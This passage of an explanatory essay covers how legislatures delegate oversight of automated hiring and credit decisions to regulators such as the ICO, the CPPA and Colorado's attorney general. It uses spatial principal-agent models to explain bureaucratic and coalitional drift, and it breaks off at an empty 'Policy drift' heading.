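# How legislatures delegate the oversight of algorithms to regulators, and how that delegation drifts

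## Legislatures, regulators and automated decisions

Legislatures rarely pass complete laws on automated decisions. They set the main duties in broad terms, then delegate to another body the power to write detailed rules, investigate firms and enforce the law. They delegate mostly because they lack time and expertise. In this field, the body that receives the power often ends up determining which decisions the law covers.

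### What an automated decision system is

An automated decision system is software that makes or shapes decisions about people by producing scores, rankings or recommendations. Some of these systems act alone, as when a lender's website refuses a loan without human involvement. Many only assist a person who makes the decision. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after software has assessed the customer's creditworthiness. Many of the risks of discrimination are similar in both cases.

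Statutory definitions of automated decision-making are broad. The California Legislature's analysis of *SB 1248* describes one already in force for state agencies, which covers scores, classifications and recommendations that "assist or replace" human discretion. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, begins with any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. Read literally, that includes pocket calculators, which is presumably why the bill excludes calculators by name, along with spell-checkers, firewalls and simple spreadsheets.

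Outsiders find these systems hard to inspect, partly because they may not know when or how the systems are used. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officers gave the riskier groups more scrutiny. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that the practice stayed unknown until a campaign group and a law firm challenged it in 2020. The Home Office dropped the tool before a court could hear the case, and the full details of the algorithm remain unknown. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ran focus groups on automated recruitment, and its *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) reports that applicants do not always know how employers use automation on them.

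People who know that an automated tool was used in their case can still run into trade secrecy. Colorado's statute gives rejected applicants a right to some information about the tool, but a firm may withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the applicant that it is doing so. Even full access to the code would not show how staff use a score. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls it "almost impossible" to prove from outside that a human actually made a given decision.

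### From statute to enforcement

US federal procedure shows the stages between a statute and a penalty quite clearly. Once a statute is enacted, an agency drafts, consults on and adopts binding rules, a stage called rulemaking. Agencies draw this power mainly from statutes, and the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains that each proposed rule must cite the legal authority behind it. The agency publishes the draft with its reasons, and anyone may comment, usually within 30 to 60 days. The agency must base its conclusions on the evidence and arguments in the record, and may not adopt a rule simply because more people wrote in favour than against.

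Harvard EELP's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) explains that courts expect an agency to answer every significant comment and to issue a final rule that is a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, so that people could have anticipated it. The rule generally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, and Congress can strike it down by a resolution that the president signs. An agency that later wants to repeal the rule must generally go through the same steps again.

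When the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) wrote its rules on automated decisions, it had to answer public comments but did not have to persuade the commenters. One letter in the agency's collected public comments objected that "automated decisionmaking" was a European term of art for decisions based solely on automated processing, so the draft definition conflicted with the statute. Others later complained that even a revised definition was too broad. The agency replied in its *FSOR Appendix B*, a file of comments and answers, that it disagreed, that the definitions were within its authority and that they served the statute's purpose of protecting privacy.

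Regulators issue guidance after a rule, or sometimes instead of one, to tell firms how they interpret the law. Under US federal law, an agency can issue guidance without consulting anybody, but the guidance generally lacks the force of law. Firms still have good reason to follow it, because the agency that issued it often decides whom to take enforcement action against. In Britain, the ICO consulted on draft guidance about automated decisions in 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version that year, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

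Investigations range from friendly conversations to formal inquiries. The ICO audited several makers of recruitment tools in 2024 and, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process with the right safeguards* (2026), made almost 300 recommendations. For a later report, it talked to employers who volunteered. The maximum penalties can be heavy. Pannone Corporate's *Making automated decisions during recruitment* gives the ICO's maximum fine as £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Penalties can also be slow to arrive. In Colorado, the attorney general must first send a notice of violation if a cure appears possible, and the firm then has 60 days to fix the violation, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

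Firms can challenge the rule or the penalty in court. Judges usually know less about the field than the agency does. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, explains that US courts work around this by checking whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered the whole record, even where they cannot judge whether it reached the right answer. But in 2024 the US Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of the statute it administers. A court can also intervene long before any penalty. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a federal order of April 2026 temporarily bars Colorado's attorney general from even opening an investigation under the state's law.

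### Who receives the power

Legislatures have several kinds of body to choose from, and the choice affects who can later move the rules.

A specialised regulator, such as the ICO or the CPPA, works in one field and has a permanent staff who know it. Such bodies often combine powers that a constitution would otherwise separate, writing rules, investigating and sometimes judging individual cases. Their independence from politicians varies. The ICO describes itself as independent, while US federal agencies formally belong to the executive branch, and a new president sets their priorities.

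Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the ICO enforces the rules on automated decisions and issues guidance, but the Secretary of State, a politician in the government of the day, can define what counts as "meaningful human involvement" in such a decision. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes this power. A minister could therefore change which decisions the rules cover.

Unlike legislatures and regulators, courts can rule only on the disputes brought to them, and this takes time. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in October 2021 whether a credit score could itself count as an automated decision. The CJEU answered in December 2023. Its ruling is binding, unlike guidance, but it settled a dispute about one credit agency and left everyone else to work out how far its reasoning applied.

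Colorado gave oversight to its elected attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, who also enforces many other laws. Under the 2026 statute, the attorney general writes the rules and may use them to clarify how much influence a tool must have before the law applies. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties to inform applicants and review their cases, and job applicants cannot sue under the statute themselves.

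Economists describe the relationship between a legislature and any body it delegates power to as one of principal and agent. The principal hands over a task, and the agent carries it out with its own aims and information. The agent's discretion is the room for choice that the statute leaves it.

### The human-involvement threshold

Much of that discretion concerns the human-involvement threshold, the legal test for how much a tool must shape a decision, relative to a person, before the law applies.

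The oldest version in wide use covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A European directive of 1995 gave people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions of this kind, and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) kept the wording. The wording spread from there, and Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that 20 of the 41 policy documents it surveyed restricted "solely" automated decisions.

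European regulators read "solely" to mean without *meaningful* human involvement, because under a literal reading an employee clicking "approve" would be enough to avoid the rule. British law now contains that phrase. Other legislatures and agencies use different tests. California's rules, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Colorado's statute applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California has a blanket exclusion for decisions that a human reviews, but Colorado does not.

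The threshold matters because it determines which rights a rejected applicant has. In Britain, if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, the applicant has the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Otherwise, the applicant has only the general protections of data law. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* says employers may choose either to put a person properly in charge of each decision or to accept the safeguards. The cheapest option is to have a person who only appears to be in charge, and critics worry that the British rules reward employers for doing this.

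The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed that their recruitment tools only supported decisions, because a manager looked at the scores before confirming the outcome. But the evidence the ICO saw suggested that managers tended to read the high scorers' applications and reject the low scorers with little or no review. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of these employers were likely making solely automated decisions. The employers were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and the ICO was not conducting an investigation, so the findings can't be used to estimate a national rate. However, employers with something to hide seem unlikely to volunteer, and if so the true picture is probably not better.

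### One thousand applicants

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 job applicants. A recruiter reads the top 50 files and picks 10 people to interview, and nobody reads the other 950. Did the tool or the recruiter make the decision?

The recruiter has a decent claim that the tool did not make the decision. The tool put a list in order, without inviting or rejecting anyone. A person chose all ten interviewees after reading their files, and could have opened file 51, or file 900, at any time. The recruiter also chose to stop at 50. Recruiters had to stop somewhere when applications came on paper, too, and people still regarded the decision as the recruiter's. The Home Office defended its visa tool in similar terms, as "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them".

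Of the 990 rejections, the recruiter made 40 after reading a file. The other 950, or 96%, followed from the score, with no human judgement about the person in question. The recruiter was responsible for leaving so many files unread, but the tool's scores determined which ones. The ICO discusses a similar case, in which a manager studies the candidates whom a tool marks green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. It treats the red rejections as solely automated, and here the recruiter did not even glance at the 950 files. In the ICO's view, the fact that people chose the tool's weights beforehand does not change this, because they did so before considering any real applicant.

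*OQ v Land Hessen* also favours this second answer. In that case, a bank made the final decision on a loan, but a low score from the credit agency SCHUFA led to refusal "in almost all cases", and the court held that the score was itself the decision. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be "a risk of circumventing" Article 22, in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Palmiotto doubts that the ruling will apply easily to other cases, because the court had clear findings that the bank had little discretion in practice. The ruling would be harder to apply to a recruiter who does sometimes open file 51.

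The two answers differ over what "the decision" is. A human made it if the only decision was whom to interview, but if each of the 1,000 applicants was the subject of a separate decision, a human made only 50 of them. The word "solely" does not settle which reading is right, and "meaningful" does not obviously settle it either. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, pointed out that a process with adequate human input overall can still leave some people with none, and that an early automated stage can rule out outcomes before a human is involved. They expected courts and regulators to struggle to find readings that were clear, fair and consistent. The ICO counts each applicant separately and requires meaningful involvement "in each decision about each candidate". Colorado's wording may avoid the problem, since a ranking that determines whose file a recruiter opens seems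 to influence all 1,000 outcomes, including the ten invitations.

A regulator could therefore adopt one answer this year and the other in five years, and 950 people would gain or lose their rights without the legislature changing a word of the statute. This is drift, in which the policy in force moves away from what the enacting legislature agreed without a new statute. The regulator, later politicians or a change in technology can cause it. The term is neutral. Legislators gave regulators discretion, and Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?* observes that there is "nothing necessarily nefarious" in their using it. Legislatures later approve some of these changes. For years the ICO told firms that a rubber stamp did not count as human involvement, while the statute said only "solely", and in 2025 Parliament wrote the regulator's reading into the law.

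## Why legislatures delegate and how they keep control

A legislature that delegates gets the knowledge of people who work on a subject full time, but it accepts that their goals may differ from its own. *Delegation* (Gehlbach, 2013) starts from this trade-off and presents formal models of the subject. Patients face the same trade-off when they leave decisions to doctors.

*Abdication or Delegation?*, by the political scientist Mathew McCubbins, distinguishes agency costs from agency losses. Agency costs are the salaries, budgets and supervision that any agent needs. Agency losses are the harm to the principal when the agent makes a choice that suits the principal badly. McCubbins argues that losses arise only when the agent can act without asking first, its aims conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective way to reverse what it did. A legislature can therefore safely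 let a regulator act on its own if the two want exactly the same thing.

Agents can also put in too little effort. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, call this slack and distinguish it from bureaucratic drift, in which the agency pursues its own goals. A regulator that takes five years to write a sloppy version of the rule legislators wanted is an example of slack. The standard model of delegation leaves out slack and covers only differing aims.

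### The spatial model

The model puts policies and their results on a line:

outcome = policy + state of the world

Suppose the line measures how strict a law on automated hiring is in practice. The policy is the strictness of the written rule, and the state is everything about tools and employers that makes the rule stricter or laxer in practice than on paper. For example, the outcome is stricter than the text if employers respond to a duty of human review by giving up automated scoring, and laxer if they pay someone to click "approve".

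The legislature wants an outcome of 0, and its loss is the square of the distance from 0, so an outcome of 3 gives it a loss of 9. The agency's loss is the square of the distance from its own preferred outcome. Only the agency sees the state before choosing a policy. The legislature knows only that the state is equally likely to be +3 or −3.

If the legislature writes the rule itself, its best policy is 0. The outcome is then +3 or −3, and the loss is 9 either way. An agency that sees the state can offset it. If the agency wants an outcome of 2, it sets a policy of −1 when the state is +3 and 5 when the state is −3. The legislature doesn't get the outcome it wants, but its loss is only 4 instead of 9. With an agency that wants an outcome of 4, the loss is 16, and the legislature would do better to write the rule itself.

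Now suppose the statute caps policy at 3. The cap changes nothing when the state is +3, because neither agency wants to go that high. When the state is −3, both agencies want to go higher (to 5 and 7), and the cap holds them to 3, the policy the legislature would have picked.

| Who sets the policy | Outcome if state is +3 | Outcome if state is −3 | Legislature's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature, fixed policy of 0 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
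| Agency that wants 2, no cap | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Agency that wants 2, cap of 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agency that wants 4, no cap | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Agency that wants 4, cap of 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

The *ally principle* is that legislatures should delegate to those who share their aims. In the example, the legislature's loss from delegating to an unrestricted agency is the square of the gap between their aims. The loss therefore shrinks as the gap narrows, and unrestricted delegation is better than the fixed rule only if the gap is below 3.

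The *uncertainty principle* is that legislatures should delegate more when they know less. If the state could only be +1 or −1, the fixed rule would produce a loss of 1, and the legislature should not delegate to either agency. If the state could be +5 or −5, the fixed rule would produce a loss of 25, and the legislature would do better delegating even to the agency that wants 4, without a cap, than keeping the fixed rule. This formalizes the usual argument for leaving the rules on a fast-moving technology to specialists.

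Limiting discretion with the cap halves the loss from both agencies, and it makes the agency that wants 4 worth using when it otherwise would not be (8 against 9). The cap works because 3 is the highest policy the legislature would choose in any state, so it blocks only choices the legislature would dislike. A legislature that cannot tell which way its agency leans needs a limit at each end. Laussel and Long (2019) reach this result for voters who write a constitution to bind future politicians. They find that the best design has a floor and a cap, and that the range between them should widen as the state of the world becomes more uncertain.

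A short list of permitted policies can do even better than a cap. If the statute allowed only −3 and +3, the agency that wants 2 would pick the legislature's favourite policy in each state, and the loss would fall to zero. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) explains why such lists leave out the middle. It compares the agency to a jury that is too keen to reach some verdict and would convict on a lesser charge when the evidence for the serious one is unclear. A judge who rules out the lesser charge gets more honest verdicts. But the legislature must know its agent well to use such a list. Given the same two options, the agency that wants 4 would choose +3 in both states, for an average loss of 18, which is worse than with no restriction. The cap is cruder, but it reduces the loss with both agencies.

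### What the results depend on

The results mostly don't depend on squaring the losses, which makes large misses count for more. If the legislature's loss were the plain distance from 0, the five rows of the table would read 3, 2, 1, 4 and 2, and every comparison with the fixed rule would come out the same way. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, reviewed the wider literature and found that surprisingly few results need legislators to be risk-averse. Many more need uncertainty to be fixed relative to policies, an assumption scholars had hardly discussed. In the worked example, every policy has the same ±3, but real policies may differ. A rule close to current practice probably has more predictable effects than a radical one, so an agency that picks a policy also picks how much risk to take.

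Whether the uncertainty principle holds also depends on how likely each state is. Anesi and Seidmann confirm it for equally likely states that spread out symmetrically, but give an example with three states of unequal probability in which greater risk makes delegation less valuable.

The ally principle assumes that agencies are equally well informed and equally able, since a competent agency whose aims differ slightly from the legislature's can easily serve it better than an incompetent ally. It also treats an agency as a single person. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, models an agency as a head and a civil servant. The civil servant moves first, and the head must spend time and effort to change the result. Suppose the civil servant wants an outcome of 3, and the head will step in only if the outcome is more than 2 away from what the head wants. A head who wants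 0, as the legislature does, ends up with 2, because the civil servant goes as far as the head will tolerate. A head who wants −2 ends up with 0. The legislature should therefore appoint a head who disagrees with it in the opposite direction from the civil servant.

Tests of the ally principle have had mixed results. Nobody has a good direct measure of what agencies want, so most researchers compare periods when one party controls both the legislature and the executive with periods of divided government. They assume that a united government can more easily appoint its allies. According to Jo's review, Epstein and O'Halloran found that the US Congress delegated less under divided government after the Second World War, as the principle predicts. Volden studied state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996 and found no such link.

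### Delegating to opponents

Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, go further and argue for an "enemy principle", under which a rational principal sometimes picks an agent who disagrees with it or whose views it cannot yet know. One of their reasons is effort, which Harvard Law School's *Gersen and Vermeule on Delegating to Enemies in Columbia Law Review* illustrates with US Supreme Court justices. Some justices hire only law clerks who share their ideology, while others see that a hard-working opponent can be more useful than a slightly lazier ally.

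The same thing can happen in the spatial model if the agency must investigate to learn the state. Suppose that the effort of investigating is equivalent to a loss of 10, and that a default policy of 0 stays in force if the agency doesn't investigate. A perfect ally loses only 9 on average under the default, so it doesn't investigate. An agency that wants 2 does investigate, because the default outcomes are 1 and 5 away from the one it prefers, for an average loss of 13. The legislature ends up losing 4 with this agency and 9 with the ally. An agency that wanted 4 would have an even stronger reason to investigate, but the legislature would lose more than it does with the ally. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen 2011), a survey of this literature, attributes the general result to Bendor and Meirowitz, who found that it holds at certain levels of uncertainty.

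A legislature may also delegate to an agency that a hostile president or governor can overrule. *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* models this case and finds that both branches can gain from executive review, because an agency that wants to avoid interference may propose policies that the legislature prefers to those the agency would have chosen without review.

### Blame, commitment and trustees

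Legislatures can defend delegation as a way to draw on expertise, but Gersen notes that legislators may also want to claim credit, avoid blame and protect their own seats. In the critics' account that McCubbins reports, the US public demanded action on problems such as unsafe food and drugs, members of Congress could not agree on what to do, and so they set up an agency and handed it the responsibility. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, adds that a coalition may never have agreed on the question and may have hidden its differences behind a vague grant of power.

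Drift is hard to measure if there was no original agreement to drift from. Legislators who put "solely automated" in a statute may have had a considered view about a recruiter who reads 50 files out of 1,000, or they may have chosen the only wording that everyone would accept. The spatial model assumes that the legislature has one preferred outcome, but sometimes its members prefer different ones.

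Legislators also delegate to constrain their successors. Today's majority may lose the next election, and a policy run by an insulated body is harder for the winners to undo. Gersen cites Volden's finding that US state legislators used insulated boards more as they faced greater political uncertainty. By delegating this way, the majority also gives up some of its own control.

A related motive is credible commitment, where a legislature delegates to limit its own ability to break a promise. The textbook case is the central bank. People know that a government that promises low inflation will be tempted to break the promise before an election, so they don't believe it. They have more reason to believe it if the government gives control of interest rates to a central bank that it cannot instruct.

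Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied European regulation, concluded that bodies of this kind are trustees rather than agents, whom a principal may correct at any time. A trustee receives power outright, to use for a stated purpose, and the legislature's commitment is worthless if it can take that power back whenever the decisions become inconvenient. This reverses the ally principle, because a legislature that fears its own future temptations should choose somebody who does not share them.

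On paper, European data protection authorities look much like trustees. The GDPR requires them to act with complete independence and forbids them to take instructions from anybody. The British version is more mixed, because the minister can redefine "meaningful human involvement". Whether a regulator is an agent or a trustee also changes what counts as misbehaviour, since a trustee may go wrong by following the current legislature's wishes, as an agent is supposed to do.

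### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can use caps and lists to limit a regulator in advance, or leave it free to act and supervise it afterwards. They seem to treat the two approaches as substitutes. Gersen cites evidence that members of Congress who sit on the committee overseeing an agency are less likely to ask for statutory limits on it, and that US states whose legislatures can veto agency rules seem to write less detailed laws.

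A legislature can enforce its supervision by passing a new statute, cutting a budget or refusing money for a particular rule. It rarely has to, because officials who know that these sanctions exist will try to stay within limits that legislators can accept. An observer therefore cannot easily tell whether a regulator that is never punished is firmly controlled or not controlled at all. The threat weakens when legislators disagree among themselves, because the regulator then needs only enough supporters in the legislature to block a new law.

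In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for legislators to find out what a regulator is doing. With *police patrols*, legislators routinely inspect the agency for problems. With *fire alarms*, they wait for the people affected to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that politicians have good reasons to prefer fire alarms. Patrols take time and may turn up problems that no voter cares about. A complaint comes from somebody who does care, and a politician who fixes the problem can take the credit. Legislators also don't need to master the technical details, as long as they can work out whether the agency is serving their interests.

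Fire-alarm oversight depends on somebody noticing the problem. Visa applicants could not complain about the Home Office tool that sorted them by nationality, because they had never heard of it. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that an alarm also achieves nothing until an individual legislator decides to intervene, and that scholars knew far less about those decisions than about the institutions around them.

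Older accounts held that legislators neglect oversight altogether. McCubbins cites the argument that everyone benefits from oversight, so no single member has much reason to do it. In more recent work, MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe congressional committees as spending considerable resources monitoring agencies, often in response to alarms. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, finds that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

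Oversight hearings could still be just for show, and *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein, 2018) tested whether they change anything. It opens with a case from 2000, when Americans learned that failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths. Congress ordered the road safety agency to build a system for collecting data on defects by mid-2002, but the work dragged under new leadership that was friendlier to industry. In 2002 a House subcommittee summoned the agency's head and sharply criticised the agency, which finished the first phase nine months later.

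To find out whether this was typical, Feinstein collected 14,431 "infractions", meaning criticisms of federal agencies in inspectors' reports, official lists of management problems and newspaper editorials. Feinstein recorded whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year and whether the problem recurred the year after. Infractions that got a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not. There were 656 infractions in an average year, and 239 of them persisted into the next. Feinstein estimates that another 47 would have persisted without hearings.

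That effect is real, though not huge, but it comes from hearings that Congress chose selectively. Feinstein finds that committees hold hearings mainly when the threat of new legislation is credible, and ignore some problems for fear that a hearing would prompt the full chamber to pass changes the committee opposes. The subcommittee that pressed the road safety agency held no hearings that year on the product safety agency, which it also oversaw, even though consumer groups were criticising that agency heavily. So the estimate applies to cases where Congress was already in a strong position. The measure of success is also a bit generous, since a problem would count as solved if inspectors and editorial writers simply stopped mentioning it.

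### Procedures as control

People usually defend rulemaking procedures as fair and as a way to get better rules. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, three political economists known together as McNollgast, argued that procedures also help politicians control agencies with little effort. Because a US agency must publish a draft and take comments, it can't present Congress with a finished policy that already has supporters. The comments show which groups care and, because taking part is expensive, roughly how much. The process takes months, which gives unhappy groups time to contact their representatives.

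Procedures can also favour chosen interests, which McNollgast called *stacking the deck*. McCubbins gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose original statute required it to invite outside groups to write its rules. Writing a rule cost more than the commission could pay, so only groups willing to cover the cost themselves came forward. More generally, strict standards of evidence and repeated chances to go to court help those who can afford lawyers, especially if the agency has few analysts and no money to support poorer participants.

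Legislators can do this without knowing what questions will come up. They need only decide who will take part in the regulator's decisions, and with what resources. This is useful in a law on a technology that nobody can predict. McNollgast's theory predicts that the participants will then push the regulator towards what the enacting coalition would have wanted.

Asimow doubts that ordinary procedures are so precise. Notice and comment gives the law's opponents the same hearing as its supporters, and tends to help whichever groups are best organised when the agency proposes the rule, who may be the ones that lost the original vote. If they complain to the legislature, its current members may have no interest in defending their predecessors' bargain. Asimow also found no evidence in the legislative history of the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 that Congress intended it as a means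 of control, although politicians with that aim might well have kept quiet about it. He does accept that some of the extra procedures Congress adds to particular statutes favour some groups over others.

Evidence from Medicare, the US health programme for older people, supports the doubters. Congress had ordered a new system for paying doctors, which would raise some fees and cut others. Balla's *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998) examined how the responsible agency treated comments on its draft rules. If the procedures favoured the groups Congress meant to help, as the theory predicts, doctors who stood to gain should have had the most influence. The agency instead responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall. Balla adds that Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, and this is only one rule. But the theory should have done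 well here, since Congress had fairly clear beneficiaries in mind.

Gersen concludes that procedures clearly matter but do not reliably deliver what the enacting coalition wanted. In the theory, Congress relies on the groups with the best access to the agency to raise the alarm, but the survey points out that these groups stay silent if the agency gives them what they want. If their wishes differ from the legislature's, they and the agency can move policy together without anybody complaining. Gersen also cites Hill and Brazier's argument that advance controls work when the coalition gives clear guidance, designs the procedure to last, and can count on courts to enforce it. A coalition that delegated because it could not agree will struggle to give clear guidance.

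Outside review can also distort an agency's work. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model a court or other overseer that can only accept or reject a rule and sees only part of the agency's effort. Such review can improve rules, because the agency has to try harder to get them through. But the agency also puts too much effort into work the overseer can see, such as a thick file of replies to comments, and too little into work it can't, such as informal talks with people who know how the industry works. Forcing the agency to disclose more does not help in their model, because the agency already wants the overseer to see its effort. Making disclosure easier would help, and so would an overseer who understands the subject.

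Agencies can often avoid the procedures entirely. Gersen notes that they usually choose how to announce a policy, and guidance needs no consultation. Courts can strike down guidance that is really a rule, but judges and scholars have long found the two hard to tell apart.

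## How delegated authority drifts

Drift has several causes, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, making a regulator more independent protects it from later politicians but gives its staff more discretion.

### Bureaucratic drift

Bureaucratic drift occurs when a regulator uses its discretion to follow its own preferences rather than the legislature's. The legislature can correct this with a new law, so the regulator's discretion depends partly on how hard it is to pass one.

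Suppose a scale from 0 to 10 measures how many decisions a law on automated hiring covers. Near 0, the law applies only if no person had any part in the decision. Near 10, it applies to any tool whose score somebody has looked at. The first chamber of the legislature wants 4, the second wants 6 and the executive wants 8, and all three must consent to a new law. Without one, coverage is 0. All three prefer 6 to 0, so they agree on 6 and leave an agency to write the rules.

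The agency wants to set the policy at 3, but both chambers and the executive would prefer 4 to that and would pass a correction. So the agency sets it at 4. The second chamber and the executive want to go back to 6, but the first chamber blocks them because it now has the policy it wanted all along.

The agency could keep any policy from 4 to 8 in place in the same way, because moving it in either direction would hurt somebody with a veto. The range is as wide as the gap between the two veto holders who disagree most. If the first chamber wanted 5.5 and the executive 6.5, the agency would have one point of room instead of four. As a general rule, McNollgast write in *The Political Economy of Law*, an agency needs to keep only one "veto player" happy enough to block a correction. This holds even if the politicians know as much as the agency does, whereas in the spatial model the agency's advantage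 came from knowing more.

The example leaves out that a president, a court or sometimes a single committee, acting alone, can punish an agency without a new law. An executive who wants 8 and can dismiss the agency's head would probably not tolerate 4 for long.

The first chamber gains from the drift in this example and may have quietly encouraged it. McCubbins, Noll and colleagues (1989) argue that every member of a coalition that has passed a law has a reason to push the agency away from the deal they made. They see an agency's structure and procedures as limits on this that the coalition agrees to in advance.

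Evidence of bureaucratic drift would include a policy that departed from the deal while the same politicians stayed in charge, along with signs that the agency's own staff wanted the change. Internal memos would help show this, as would a long record of the staff publicly arguing for it. The legislature's silence proves little. Weingast lists the facts that scholars usually cite as evidence that US agencies are out of control: Congress rarely holds hearings, reviews budgets and appointments superficially, and often knows little about what agencies do. A Congress satisfied with the agencies would behave in much the same way, and so might one in which one chamber is furious and the other refuses to act.

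Bureaucratic drift includes agencies doing too little, though people tend to picture it as an agency grabbing power. Gersen gives two examples. The US Food and Drug Administration said for many years that it had no authority over tobacco, then decided that it did, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it did not. The Environmental Protection Agency insisted that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, but the Court ruled in 2007 that it did.

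### Coalitional drift

Coalitional drift occurs when politicians with different aims later gain control of the regulator or the legislature. A new majority can repeal its predecessors' law, but *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) suggests that it may be easier to use oversight and budgets to make agencies apply the old law differently.

Suppose an executive who wants coverage at 7 wins the next election and appoints an agency head who agrees. Coverage rises from 4 to 7 without any change to the statute. Both chambers would prefer 6, but the new executive vetoes any bill that would lower it.

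The change of government brought policy closer to what the legislature had agreed. The new policy, at 7, is one point from the original deal, while the old policy was two points away. To employers, though, this looks like a large change that nobody voted for. The size of a change in policy therefore doesn't show how far the policy has drifted.

An appointee's power over an agency is limited. McNollgast describe a president's power over agencies as more negative than positive, because an agency can much more easily slow a programme down or leave money unspent than carry out a policy that the statute doesn't support. A new executive who wants less regulation therefore probably has an easier time than one who wants more.

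Formal independence makes this kind of control harder but does not rule it out. In the early 1970s, the US president initially proposed putting a new consumer safety agency inside a government department. Consumer groups fought the plan, and Congress made the agency independent. Rodriguez (1994), in *The Positive Political Dimensions of Regulatory Reform*, observes that the president kept the same formal powers, but they became harder to use.

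Rodriguez also describes a later fight over presidential review of draft rules. President George H. W. Bush set up a Council on Competitiveness to check that new regulations did not cost business more than they were worth. Critics objected that it could steer agencies away from what Congress had told them to do. Congress threatened to cut the council's funding, and the White House kept it running on part of the vice president's budget.

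Timing is the best clue to coalitional drift. The policy should change soon after an election or an appointment, and the same career staff may now defend the opposite position. If a policy survives a change of party at the top, the drift more likely reflects the agency's own preferences.

### The trade-off between them

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1989 that the remedies for these two kinds of drift work against each other. Politicians can keep an agency close to the deal by giving it a head they can dismiss and a budget they must renew. But their successors inherit the same controls and can use them to move the agency away from the deal.

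The choice between an independent agency and one under political control then depends on how likely the enacting coalition is to lose power. Suppose the coalition agreed on a policy of 6, and its loss each term is the squared distance between the actual policy and 6. An agency under political control keeps policy at 6 while the coalition is in office, but moves it three points if the opposition wins the next election. An independent agency that prefers 5 sets policy at 5 whoever wins. Over two terms, the coalition's loss with the independent agency is 1 + 1 = 2. With the politically controlled agency, its loss is zero in the first term, and 9 in the second if the opposition has won. The coalition should therefore choose independence if it thinks its chance of losing power is above 2 in 9, or about 22%.

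This fits Volden's finding about insulated boards in US states. Gersen also cites work by Wood and Bohte linking agencies' independence to legislative turnover and conflict between the legislature and the executive.

A majority whose party also holds the presidency can limit drift by making an agency finish its rules before the next election, while its allies still supervise the agency. MacDonald and McGrath studied US federal laws from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress set more deadlines for rules when one party controlled both branches. Agencies also finished rules faster in those periods, and faster still with a deadline. A finished rule is harder for successors to undo because the agency generally has to repeat the whole procedure. However, Gersen warns that an unreasonable deadline can produce a bad rule that a court then strikes down. A deadline also can't settle questions that no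 one has thought of yet.

Jonathan Macey, a law professor, argued in 1992 that legislators could avoid the trade-off and limit both kinds of drift by choosing carefully what an agency is responsible for. An agency that regulates a single industry will hear mainly from that industry, whoever is in power, so legislators can "hardwire" it to the groups that supported the original law. McNollgast thought that slow procedures gave legislators time to step in, but Macey pointed out that they also give later legislators and newly organised groups time to shape the policy.

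Shepsle replied in the same issue of the journal that if friendly legislators can easily watch and influence an agency, unfriendly legislators, including those who opposed the law, can do so just as easily.

Hardwiring has another weakness. As Rodriguez summarises Macey's argument, the agency's preferences will shift as those of the interest groups shift. The agency therefore follows the groups even when they move away from the deal. Suppose that makers of hiring software supported coverage of 6 because they feared something worse. Once that fear passes, they will want less than 6, and so will an agency hardwired to them.

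### Policy drift

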